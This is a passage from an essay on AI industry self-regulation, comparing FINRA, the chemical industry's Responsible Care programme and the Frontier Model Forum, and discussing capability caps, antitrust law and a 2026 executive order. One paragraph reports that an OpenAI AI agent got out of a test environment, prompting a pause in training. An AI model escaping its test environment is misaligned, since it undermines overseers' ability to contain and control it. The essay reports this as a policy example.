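The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, has worked through self-regulatory organisations since 1934. As Thomas explains, a company listing its shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but every brokerage firm and registered representative must belong to FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and raises its $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as the SEC's, from the industry.

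FINRA writes rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and how firms supervise their staff. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major rewrite takes effect only after the public has commented and the SEC has approved it, which often takes a few months.

FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. If they find one, FINRA can fine a broker, order repayment to customers, or suspend or permanently bar the broker. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

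The SEC also regulates how FINRA governs itself, and currently requires a majority of its directors to be independent of the industry. Some of this supervision followed scandals. In 1994, researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing boards.

#### Whether its force is borrowed

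FINRA gets most of its power from the legal requirement to join it. If Congress repealed only that requirement, FINRA could still write rules, investigate its members and expel them. But an expelled broker could keep trading and would lose only the customers who cared about membership, and a firm facing a large fine could resign instead of paying.

Some groups need much less help to control their members. Ogus cites research on diamond traders as an example of informal control, which tends to work in small groups where power is widely spread and members keep dealing with one another. A trader who cheats may have no business left if the others refuse to deal with them, regardless of the law.

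FINRA is still self-regulation even though it relies on the law to give its rules force. People who sign a contract also rely on the courts to enforce it, but the terms are still their own. Brokers pay for FINRA, the industry has seats on its board, and FINRA's staff draft and apply the rules. The critics are right that the law makes FINRA's penalties matter, but FINRA can be both self-regulation and legal regulation, as can California's scheme for AI developers.

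### A programme without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to regulate its members without outside enforcement. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that they emerged in industries the public saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

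The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required practices such as a programme to keep reducing waste, but did not set how much to reduce it. Each company set its own targets, assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

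The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had not expelled any for doing so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

#### What King and Lenox found

Some scholars expected companies to join to improve their reputations and then do nothing. Others thought that embarrassment in front of fellow chief executives, new shared values and exchanging good ideas would change behaviour without penalties. King and Lenox (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000) tested both predictions on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

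They measured pollution with a federal register in which plants report their releases of toxic chemicals. Because some chemicals are far more harmful than others, they weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the smallest spill that triggers an emergency report. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

Large plants naturally emit more, and some products are dirtier to make. King and Lenox therefore estimated, for each year and each branch of the industry, how much a plant of a given size would be expected to emit. A plant's score was based on the difference:

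relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than others of its size and type. Each company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants given more weight. The study tracked how these averages changed from year to year.

Companies in Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than the rest, but also dirtier for their size and type. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the speed-up after 1990 came from companies outside the programme. Members improved no faster than they had before 1990, and more slowly than non-members.

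The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies in another test, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect an effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care made its members cleaner.

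King and Lenox contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The institute has twice given its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered it to shut down. They suggested that industry bodies need "informed outsiders" who can find out what members are doing and penalise them.

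#### Audits and expulsion

The chemical industry partly did this. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reports that by 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later described auditing and mandatory compliance as features of the whole programme. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping to bring about the improvement.

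The best evidence on expulsion comes from a 2003 comparison of four trade associations' programmes. Lenox and Nash found that more polluting firms tended to join programmes without real sanctions, but not the forest industry's programme, which had expelled members. A credible threat of expulsion can therefore improve a programme by discouraging companies that don't intend to comply from joining.

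The effect of the audits is harder to judge. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied Responsible Care up to 2001, mostly before outside certification, and found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that the programme made accidents much less likely. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, so companies may have followed the parts of the programme that also protected them.

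AI companies have similarly mixed motives. A developer loses a lot if someone steals its model, but most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people. If the chemical industry is a guide, a voluntary body will do more for security than for safeguards that mainly protect other people.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do to a member

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models. By April 2026, according to Thomas, every major frontier developer belonged to it except Elon Musk's xAI. The forum helps its members coordinate how they manage risk. It can publish recommended practices, bring safety staff together and arrange for companies to tell one another about threats.

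The forum can't stop a member from releasing a model. According to Thomas, it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. If the other members expelled a developer, it would lose access to their discussions and suffer some embarrassment, but it could keep training and selling models, as xAI did from outside the forum. The forum is therefore closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA.

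An industry's small size could help it police itself, since a dozen companies can watch one another more easily than 3,000 brokers can. But diamond traders punish a cheat by refusing to trade with him, and AI developers mostly compete with one another rather than trade. Refusing to deal with a developer does it little harm unless it needs something from the others, such as computing power.

### Giving the forum legal powers

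Thomas proposes to turn the forum into a FINRA for AI. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds, such as those for computing power and revenue, to join the forum. The agency would recognise the forum as the industry's self-regulatory organisation, approve its rules and make the final decision on its penalties. Fees from developers would fund the forum, so it could offer technical staff higher salaries than the government can.

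The agency has the final say partly for constitutional reasons. American courts limit how much government power Congress can give a private body, and Congress usually stays within those limits by having a public agency supervise that body.

Safety rules could include minimum testing periods, outside audits and a minimum share of revenue spent on safety. Small changes would take effect at once, as they do at FINRA, so the forum could replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress. The agency could suspend the change if it disagreed.

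California's SB 813, which was pending when Thomas wrote, would license independent organisations to verify AI companies and give legal protection to companies that passed. Thomas objects that participation would be voluntary, so a developer that wanted to skimp on safety could stay out.

#### Objections

The most obvious objection is capture. A FINRA for AI would have perhaps a dozen members, each rich and politically influential, and Thomas would give every one a seat on the board. Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least let outsiders see and challenge that influence. The board would also include independent directors, but Thomas does not say how many. If there were 12 members, the board would need at least 13 independent directors to have the independent majority that the SEC requires at FINRA.

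Established developers might also write rules that keep newcomers out, as the professions have. Thomas thinks this is less of a danger in AI because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs would deter few newcomers. That seems right for a safety test that costs a few million dollars, but it is less convincing for a rule that delays a release by six months, since a newcomer with no other product may run out of money while it waits.

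Thomas also claims that competition left Anthropic "no choice" but to abandon its safety commitments. Anthropic gave other reasons too, including ambiguous thresholds and security standards that it thought no company could meet alone. A compulsory body would stop rivals from undercutting a careful member, but it would still have to write a clear threshold and decide what to do if nobody knew how to meet it. An American statute also could not bind a foreign developer that does no business in the United States.

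In a shorter version for the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark Thomas concedes that many governance details are still unspecified. The financial model has also failed at times, and SLCG's complaint that FINRA left some brokerages unrestricted is a warning that a body can have strong powers and not use them.

### The proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement among developers that would not have to wait for Congress. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender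 humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

OpenAI suggests measuring the limit in perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

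In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for a measure of intelligence, and thanks OpenAI for publishing its own figures at some disadvantage to itself.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. His figures are for loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and so carries the same information.

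But Kaplan thinks basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss is also easy to game. And a cap on it would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap does not cover.

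Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests how large this gap might be. Ivanov compared publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity over time. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models. If the leading developers' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

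#### Who would enforce it

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for a first proposal, but the proposed limit doesn't forbid anything until someone sets a number.

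The other developers could punish a breach by crossing the limit themselves. This would not deter the companies that Karnofsky thinks would rather race, and it would start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. An outside evaluator such as METR could check the figures if companies let it in, but it could not fine anyone. The Frontier Model Forum could expel the offender, though the effect would be modest, as already described. None of these enforcers could make a developer stop, so that would take a government.

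Companies sometimes slow or pause their work without an agreement. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", when one of its AI agents got out of a test environment in September. Hours before OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying a training run by at least six weeks and would now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. But each company chose how long to wait and can change its mind.

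### What antitrust law allows

Even if the developers agreed on penalties, using them might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. King and Lenox mention antitrust law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

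A safety purpose does not generally excuse an industry rule that restrains competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended an ethics rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that a trade cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement among AI companies to slow development because racing is dangerous would rest on an argument close to the one the court rejected.

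On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over something looser than a pact, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's statement as an offer, Altman's as an acceptance, and the talk of a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

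Antitrust law does not prohibit a company from slowing down by itself. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each developer could individually adopt common limits, perhaps to stay within that law. This might not work, because courts can infer an agreement from what competitors say to one another in public.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to coordinate on safety. Most opposed an exemption, some because antitrust law traditionally disfavors exemptions and others because they doubted Congress would write a good one. One warned that industries had used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards before. Many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, which can tell companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. Another expert suggested a standard-setting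 organisation. Developers could probably use such a body to agree on how to test a model, but an agreement not to build a model is much riskier.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked Congress and federal regulators not just for guidance but for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests it sees the request as a way to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

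Thomas's statutory body would largely avoid this problem, as FINRA does, because Congress would have authorised the coordination and an agency would supervise it. An exemption alone would let developers agree to slow down without fear of being sued, but they would still need someone to check the figures and punish a company that cheated.

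## What people mean by self-regulation in the AI debate

If Congress gave AI companies the antitrust exemption they want, they could agree on safety rules among themselves, and many people would call that self-regulation. People also use the term for one company's promises, for the board that oversees a company, and for a country that has no AI law. These can fail in different ways:

| Meaning | Example | How it can fail |
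|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledges | The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 | A company breaks or withdraws its pledge |
| A company's internal structure | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The overseers cannot control the managers |
| An industry body | A FINRA for AI | The members capture the body or ignore it |
| The absence of law | No federal statute on releasing frontier models | Companies do harm that a law would have prevented |

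People on both sides often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

Before the crisis at OpenAI, critics of AI self-regulation mostly used the term to mean pledges by companies. Griffin (2023), who worked on public policy at Mozilla, wrote in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* that without penalties or a watchdog, the White House commitments were "nothing more than a handshake agreement". Griffin was equally suspicious of the new Frontier Model Forum, which could not penalise anyone either.

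The crisis at OpenAI drew attention to how AI companies govern themselves internally. OpenAI and Anthropic had given their boards unusually wide discretion to resist the pressure for profit, and *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* counts this among the most ambitious attempts at socially minded corporate governance. When OpenAI's board failed to keep its chief executive out after firing him, many people judged self-regulation in general by that failure.

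### The verdict of November 2023

Lostri and colleagues published their essay eleven days after the board dismissed Sam Altman. They called meaningful self-regulation a chimera, "especially through clever corporate forms". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI gave a nonprofit board control of the company so that the board could put caution ahead of profit.
2. The board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to, and had to take him back within days.
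3. Any company that values both safety and sales will have to choose between them, and commercial pressure is hard to resist for long.
4. So voluntary commitments are unreliable too, and if society wants AI to slow down, the government will have to make it.

The first two steps are about internal structure and the conclusion is about pledges, so the third step has to connect them. One boardroom failure is weak evidence for a claim about every AI company.

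OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but its failure to restrain the company doesn't show that a promise would fail too, even if the board was the strongest form of self-regulation available. To remove Altman for good, the directors needed hundreds of employees to accept their decision, whereas a company can keep a promise to publish its test results without anyone having to defeat the chief executive. Companies did keep some of the White House commitments, as far as their public disclosures show, and did badly on others.

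Lostri and colleagues also assumed that the board acted because Altman was moving too fast, though they admitted that the immediate cause was unclear. If WilmerHale was right that safety was not the reason, the episode was not a straightforward contest between a safety rule and profit, though money still helps explain why the board's decision did not last.

The essay's comparison with cybersecurity is better evidence about pledges. For decades, the American government relied on voluntary frameworks to persuade software makers to secure their products. Lostri and colleagues report that this approach was widely considered a failure, and that the Biden administration then called for holding manufacturers more accountable. Secure design slows development, and buyers rarely reward it. The comparison covers many companies over many years, and their incentives resemble those of an AI developer.

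The conclusion also has more support now than it had in 2023. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, partly because of its competitors, much as the third step would predict. But the essay does not discuss industry bodies with power over their members, such as FINRA, so its conclusion about self-regulation does not cover them.

ProMarket (2024) drew a narrower lesson from the same events, which was that insulating a board from investors is not enough, because someone also has to make sure the board keeps to its mission. The article asked, "Who can enforce the promise of a safe AGI?", a question that would remain even if OpenAI's directors had won. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is roughly as capable as a person at most tasks.

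### Two former directors and their successors

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and both left the board when he returned. In *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board*, published in *The Economist* in May 2024, they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure might become a model for others. They thought that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI.

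They said Altman's conduct had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. They also thought it was a bad sign that, since his return, he had rejoined the board and senior safety staff had left. They concluded that governments had to start building effective regulation, but warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies.

Toner and McCauley's argument relies mainly on self-regulation in the sense of a company's internal structure, which they had seen fail. They extend the lesson to other companies by claiming that OpenAI was the most promising case. That claim is open to question, because a company with less to lose from a walkout might have done better.

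Four days later Bret Taylor, the new chair of OpenAI's board, and Larry Summers, another new director, replied in the same magazine. They relied on WilmerHale's review, which had involved dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, and said it rejected the idea that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024) quotes them as calling Altman "highly forthcoming", based on six months of almost daily contact with the company.

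Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that Taylor and Summers were answering a charge nobody had made, because the old board had complained about Altman's candour and had never said that an immediate safety problem forced it to act. Marcus is right about the board's original statement. But Toner and McCauley had since connected Altman's conduct to the oversight of safety, so the new directors had some reason to discuss safety.

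Even if Taylor and Summers were right about Altman, they did not answer the argument about self-governance, because a chief executive who cooperates with the board doesn't show that the board could control one who did not. They also did not argue that companies should be left to govern themselves. Reuters reports that the new board agreed with its former members that AI requires effective regulation. The board had also just formed another internal structure, a safety and security committee led by directors. The two pairs of directors disagreed much more about what had happened at OpenAI than about whether governments should regulate AI.

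### "A myth" in the Senate

That September, Toner told a Senate subcommittee that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's responsible AI team, said at the same hearing that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth".

Taken literally, Harris was saying that there is no such thing as self-regulation, but his evidence was about what companies had stopped doing. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players* (Miller, 2024) reports that Harris had worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams and told the senators that neither still existed. He also cited a study of social media companies that had laid off staff and withdrawn policies against hate and harassment. In these examples, self-regulation existed and then ended, which supports the claim that it does not work, or does not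 last, rather than the claim that it is contradictory.

Other witnesses had similar experiences. William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after his team was cut back, and thought the company prioritized releasing products over rigorous testing. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Microsoft and Google, said promotions and raises encouraged employees to release products quickly. These witnesses had seen things that outsiders can't, though former employees who testify against their industry may be unusually dissatisfied.

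Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, gave a more favourable account of the pledges, saying companies had kept their promise to publish test results alongside major new systems. Miller also asked the original signatories what they had done. Most described tests, research and information-sharing, but none used the word "audit".

Buchanan and Harris could both be right, because a company can publish a report with every model, as it promised, while cutting the team that might have found the problems. Miller's article also uses "self-regulation" in another sense, to mean the main tool for controlling AI companies while no American law specifically controls them. The word therefore covers the pledges companies were keeping, the teams they had closed and the absence of a law from Congress.

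### The alternative to SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety protocols and hire independent auditors, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An early version would have created a state division to set and enforce standards, but lawmakers removed that provision after opposition from industry.

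CEPA, a think tank, presented a "self-regulatory model" as an alternative to the California approach because it expected Republicans and industry lobbyists to block anything like SB 1047 in Congress. It thought this model "could prove politically palatable". The model would presumably need Congress's approval, which suggests an industry body with some official standing, since companies can make promises without a vote.

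Someone told only that self-regulation was the alternative to SB 1047 could easily have thought self-regulation meant leaving the companies alone. Presenting the two as alternatives also hides how much self-regulation the bill contained. It would have made developers follow protocols they wrote themselves, which is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. The bill's opponents objected more strongly to its ban on dangerous releases, which would have applied even to releases that a developer's protocol allowed.

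Many opponents of California's SB 1047 did not defend self-regulation. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because it selected models by size and cost, and he thought smaller models used in sensitive settings might be just as dangerous. He agreed with its author that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But Congress passed no law on frontier AI, so in practice the veto left the companies with their voluntary policies until California's SB 53 took effect in 2026.

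Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak defended this kind of situation more openly. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, quotes him as saying that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". Sunak, who had organised the first international AI safety summit in 2023, now thought that companies were working well with security researchers in London who tested their models for dangers. "Self-rule" is only partly accurate here, because outsiders did some of the testing, but the companies had chosen to let them in and could decide what to do about the results.

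### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a similar arrangement in the United States. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The signed order gave officials 60 days to do two things.

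They had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models qualify.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

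- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. The developer could let the government examine the model from 1 September, and release it to the public some time after the banks and power companies have received it. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

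The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also does not require developers to wait for approval or fix the problems that officials find. But a summary attached to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order as "requiring developers to submit their systems". The title, which calls the regime voluntary, is more accurate. A "voluntary regulatory regime" is a contradiction under the critics' legal definition, but it makes sense under Black's broad definition, because the government is trying to change what developers do by testing models against a standard.

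The review under the executive order is not really self-regulation, however, because the government writes the test and judges the result. The developer decides only whether to take part and what to do afterwards. California, by contrast, lets the developer write the rules and then compels it to follow them.

#### How the government carried it out

In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting, but the administration did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with the most advanced abilities that pose a risk to national security. A source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework seems to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. It could also restrict how a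 company uses an unreleased model internally, because the developer's employees may have only limited access to the model while the government reviews it.

People with very different politics criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, thought the arrangement might protect the public too little, and said a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it gave officials too much power and complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Both problems are possible when outsiders can't read the rules.

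#### Whether the review is voluntary

A developer that refuses a review breaks no law, so the review is voluntary in the legal sense. But people also call a choice voluntary when someone could reasonably have refused. Under H. L. A. Hart's distinction between having an obligation and being obliged, a developer has no obligation to submit its model but may still feel obliged to if refusing could have serious consequences.

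The government has several ways to put pressure on developers that refuse to cooperate. The order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the government took export-control action over Anthropic's latest models because of cybersecurity concerns. BBB National Programs, which describes the episode, mentions reports by 15 June that officials might soon modify the action. That account does not show that Anthropic had refused a review or that the government was punishing it for refusing. But any developer deciding whether to cooperate now knows that officials can restrict a model by other means.

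Lawyers saw the same possibility in the order itself. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies that stay out may face informal pressure, and that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards of care. If a company skipped the review and its model later caused damage, a victim's lawyer could point out that every other major developer had accepted one. A court would not have to treat this as proof of negligence, but might count it against the company.

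How voluntary the review is depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. If officials would restrict a dangerous model whether or not its developer had cooperated, the restriction is not a penalty for refusing. If they restrict models only when developers refuse, the review is close to what Black calls coerced self-regulation, except that the state also sets the standard. The public can't easily tell which is happening, because the tests are classified and the framework is private.

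### Review, accountability and self-policing

In response to this order, BBB National Programs distinguished voluntary review from independent industry self-regulation. In a voluntary review, a company and the government exchange information about risks, but accountability also requires a way to check whether the company keeps its commitments. BBB National Programs therefore reserves "self-regulation" for oversight by an industry body and objects when people use the word for mere cooperation with officials.

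This distinction is useful because a company could pass every review and still mislead its customers about safety. But the organisation is less clear about what makes companies follow an industry body's rules. Its examples of successful schemes include advertising standards and financial reporting. The law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, whereas an advertiser can often ignore an industry body and risk only bad publicity or a referral to a government agency. If joining an AI scheme were voluntary, a developer could decline to join, just as it could refuse a review.

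The companies and the White House blurred these meanings again on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points centred on internal controls and independent audits. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, give oversight staff enough power, and have an independent committee of the board review reports on their controls.

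The agreement is a set of pledges to improve internal structures, made while the president opposed federal legislation. The White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a description of it as "almost like a constitution", but it lacks a constitution's usual provision for overruling those in power.

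In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards "a self-regulation standard". That description is fair if the audits lead to common standards that someone other than the company applies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also called the commitment only a start. When the companies signed, though, each of them could still withdraw without penalty.

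Critics can also move between meanings of self-regulation. Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* dismisses companies' ethics guidelines as "techwashing", then cites Wall Street to show the dangers of self-regulation. But brokers belong to a body, FINRA, that can bar them from the trade, which an ethics guideline can't do. If finance went wrong despite FINRA, that may be a reason to doubt a similar body for AI, but it is weak evidence about ethics guidelines.

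According to a summary by AI Directory, a *Financial Times* column took the court fight between Elon Musk and OpenAI as a sign that self-policing is not enough for the most powerful AI companies. The columnist thought it hard to trust company leaders to set and follow their own safety rules when huge businesses and personal rivalries are in conflict. But the case did not test anyone's safety rules, since Musk's claims concerned charitable assets and he lost because he sued too late. The column's other example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, was more relevant because the model could find thousands of weaknesses in software, which would endanger many people who had no say in its release.

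### What the defenders get right

Defenders of self-regulation often begin with the speed of change. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had helped make the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. But a standards body could also update rules quickly. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to FINRA because he thought testing needed to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

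Another argument is that the people who understand AI models best work for the companies. An article in Fortune (2026) agrees that most expertise on frontier safety is inside the companies, but argues that some of it should move outside. It says evaluators such as METR and the large audit firms already have much of the necessary skill, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. The companies' expertise is therefore a good reason to let them help write the rules, but a weak reason to let them alone judge whether they have complied.

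Distrust of the state is harder to answer. A government that can block a model might use that power to favour friendly companies or control the model's answers. The *Financial Times* columnist took this risk seriously and wanted independent institutions that could limit dangers without giving governments too much control. The June order also shows that the state can intervene even without binding law. Officials acting under a published statute have to explain which rule a company broke, and the company can challenge them in court. A company that agrees to a private framework gives up much of that protection, so people who distrust the state have some reason to prefer a clear law.

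Companies have also restrained themselves without a law or even a formal pledge. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, argues that self-governance has failed in many ways, but that it largely kept developers from using training techniques that make models more capable and harder to understand. This was a norm of the kind Ogus described, which a group upholds by disapproval. It apparently lasted until OpenAI reportedly broke it with its Astra model, and the newsletter warns that others may now follow. The case supports both defenders and critics of self-regulation, because the norm influenced companies for some time but disapproval apparently did not stop OpenAI from breaking it.

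### Replacing the word with a description

Black warned against drawing conclusions from the label "regulation", and one way to follow her advice is to leave it out. Several of the claims above then look like this:

- **Lostri and colleagues:** a board cannot hold back a profitable company for long, and neither can the company's promises.
- **Harris:** companies close their safety teams when no law makes them keep them.
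- **Sunak:** governments need not pass a law while companies let outsiders test their models.
- **BBB National Programs:** a body independent of each company should set standards and check whether companies meet them.
- **Trump:** companies will keep their promises about audits and controls without a legal penalty.

Harris and BBB National Programs no longer seem to disagree, although Harris called voluntary self-regulation a myth and BBB National Programs recommends industry self-regulation. An independent body might catch a company that had closed its safety team. Trump and Harris still disagree because they have different expectations of how companies will behave, and evidence about companies' conduct could show which of them is right.

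Black expected the same dispute over the word "governance", and it appears in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, a talk given to an effective altruism audience. The talk pointed out that if governance means regulation and legislation, states have to do it.

Some disagreements about self-regulation would remain even if everyone used the term the same way. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared plans that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published by July. All three wanted independent testing and an American-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role. Someone has to decide whether a model that fails a test can go on sale, and a company, an industry body and a government may decide differently.

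People also disagree about whether voluntary arrangements delay laws. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that they can weaken political support for binding rules by creating an appearance of accountability. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) provides some evidence of this tactic. It reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits while AI companies were calling for rules. But pledges can also prepare the way for a law. The White House described its 2023 commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and many developers had already published safety frameworks when California made them compulsory.
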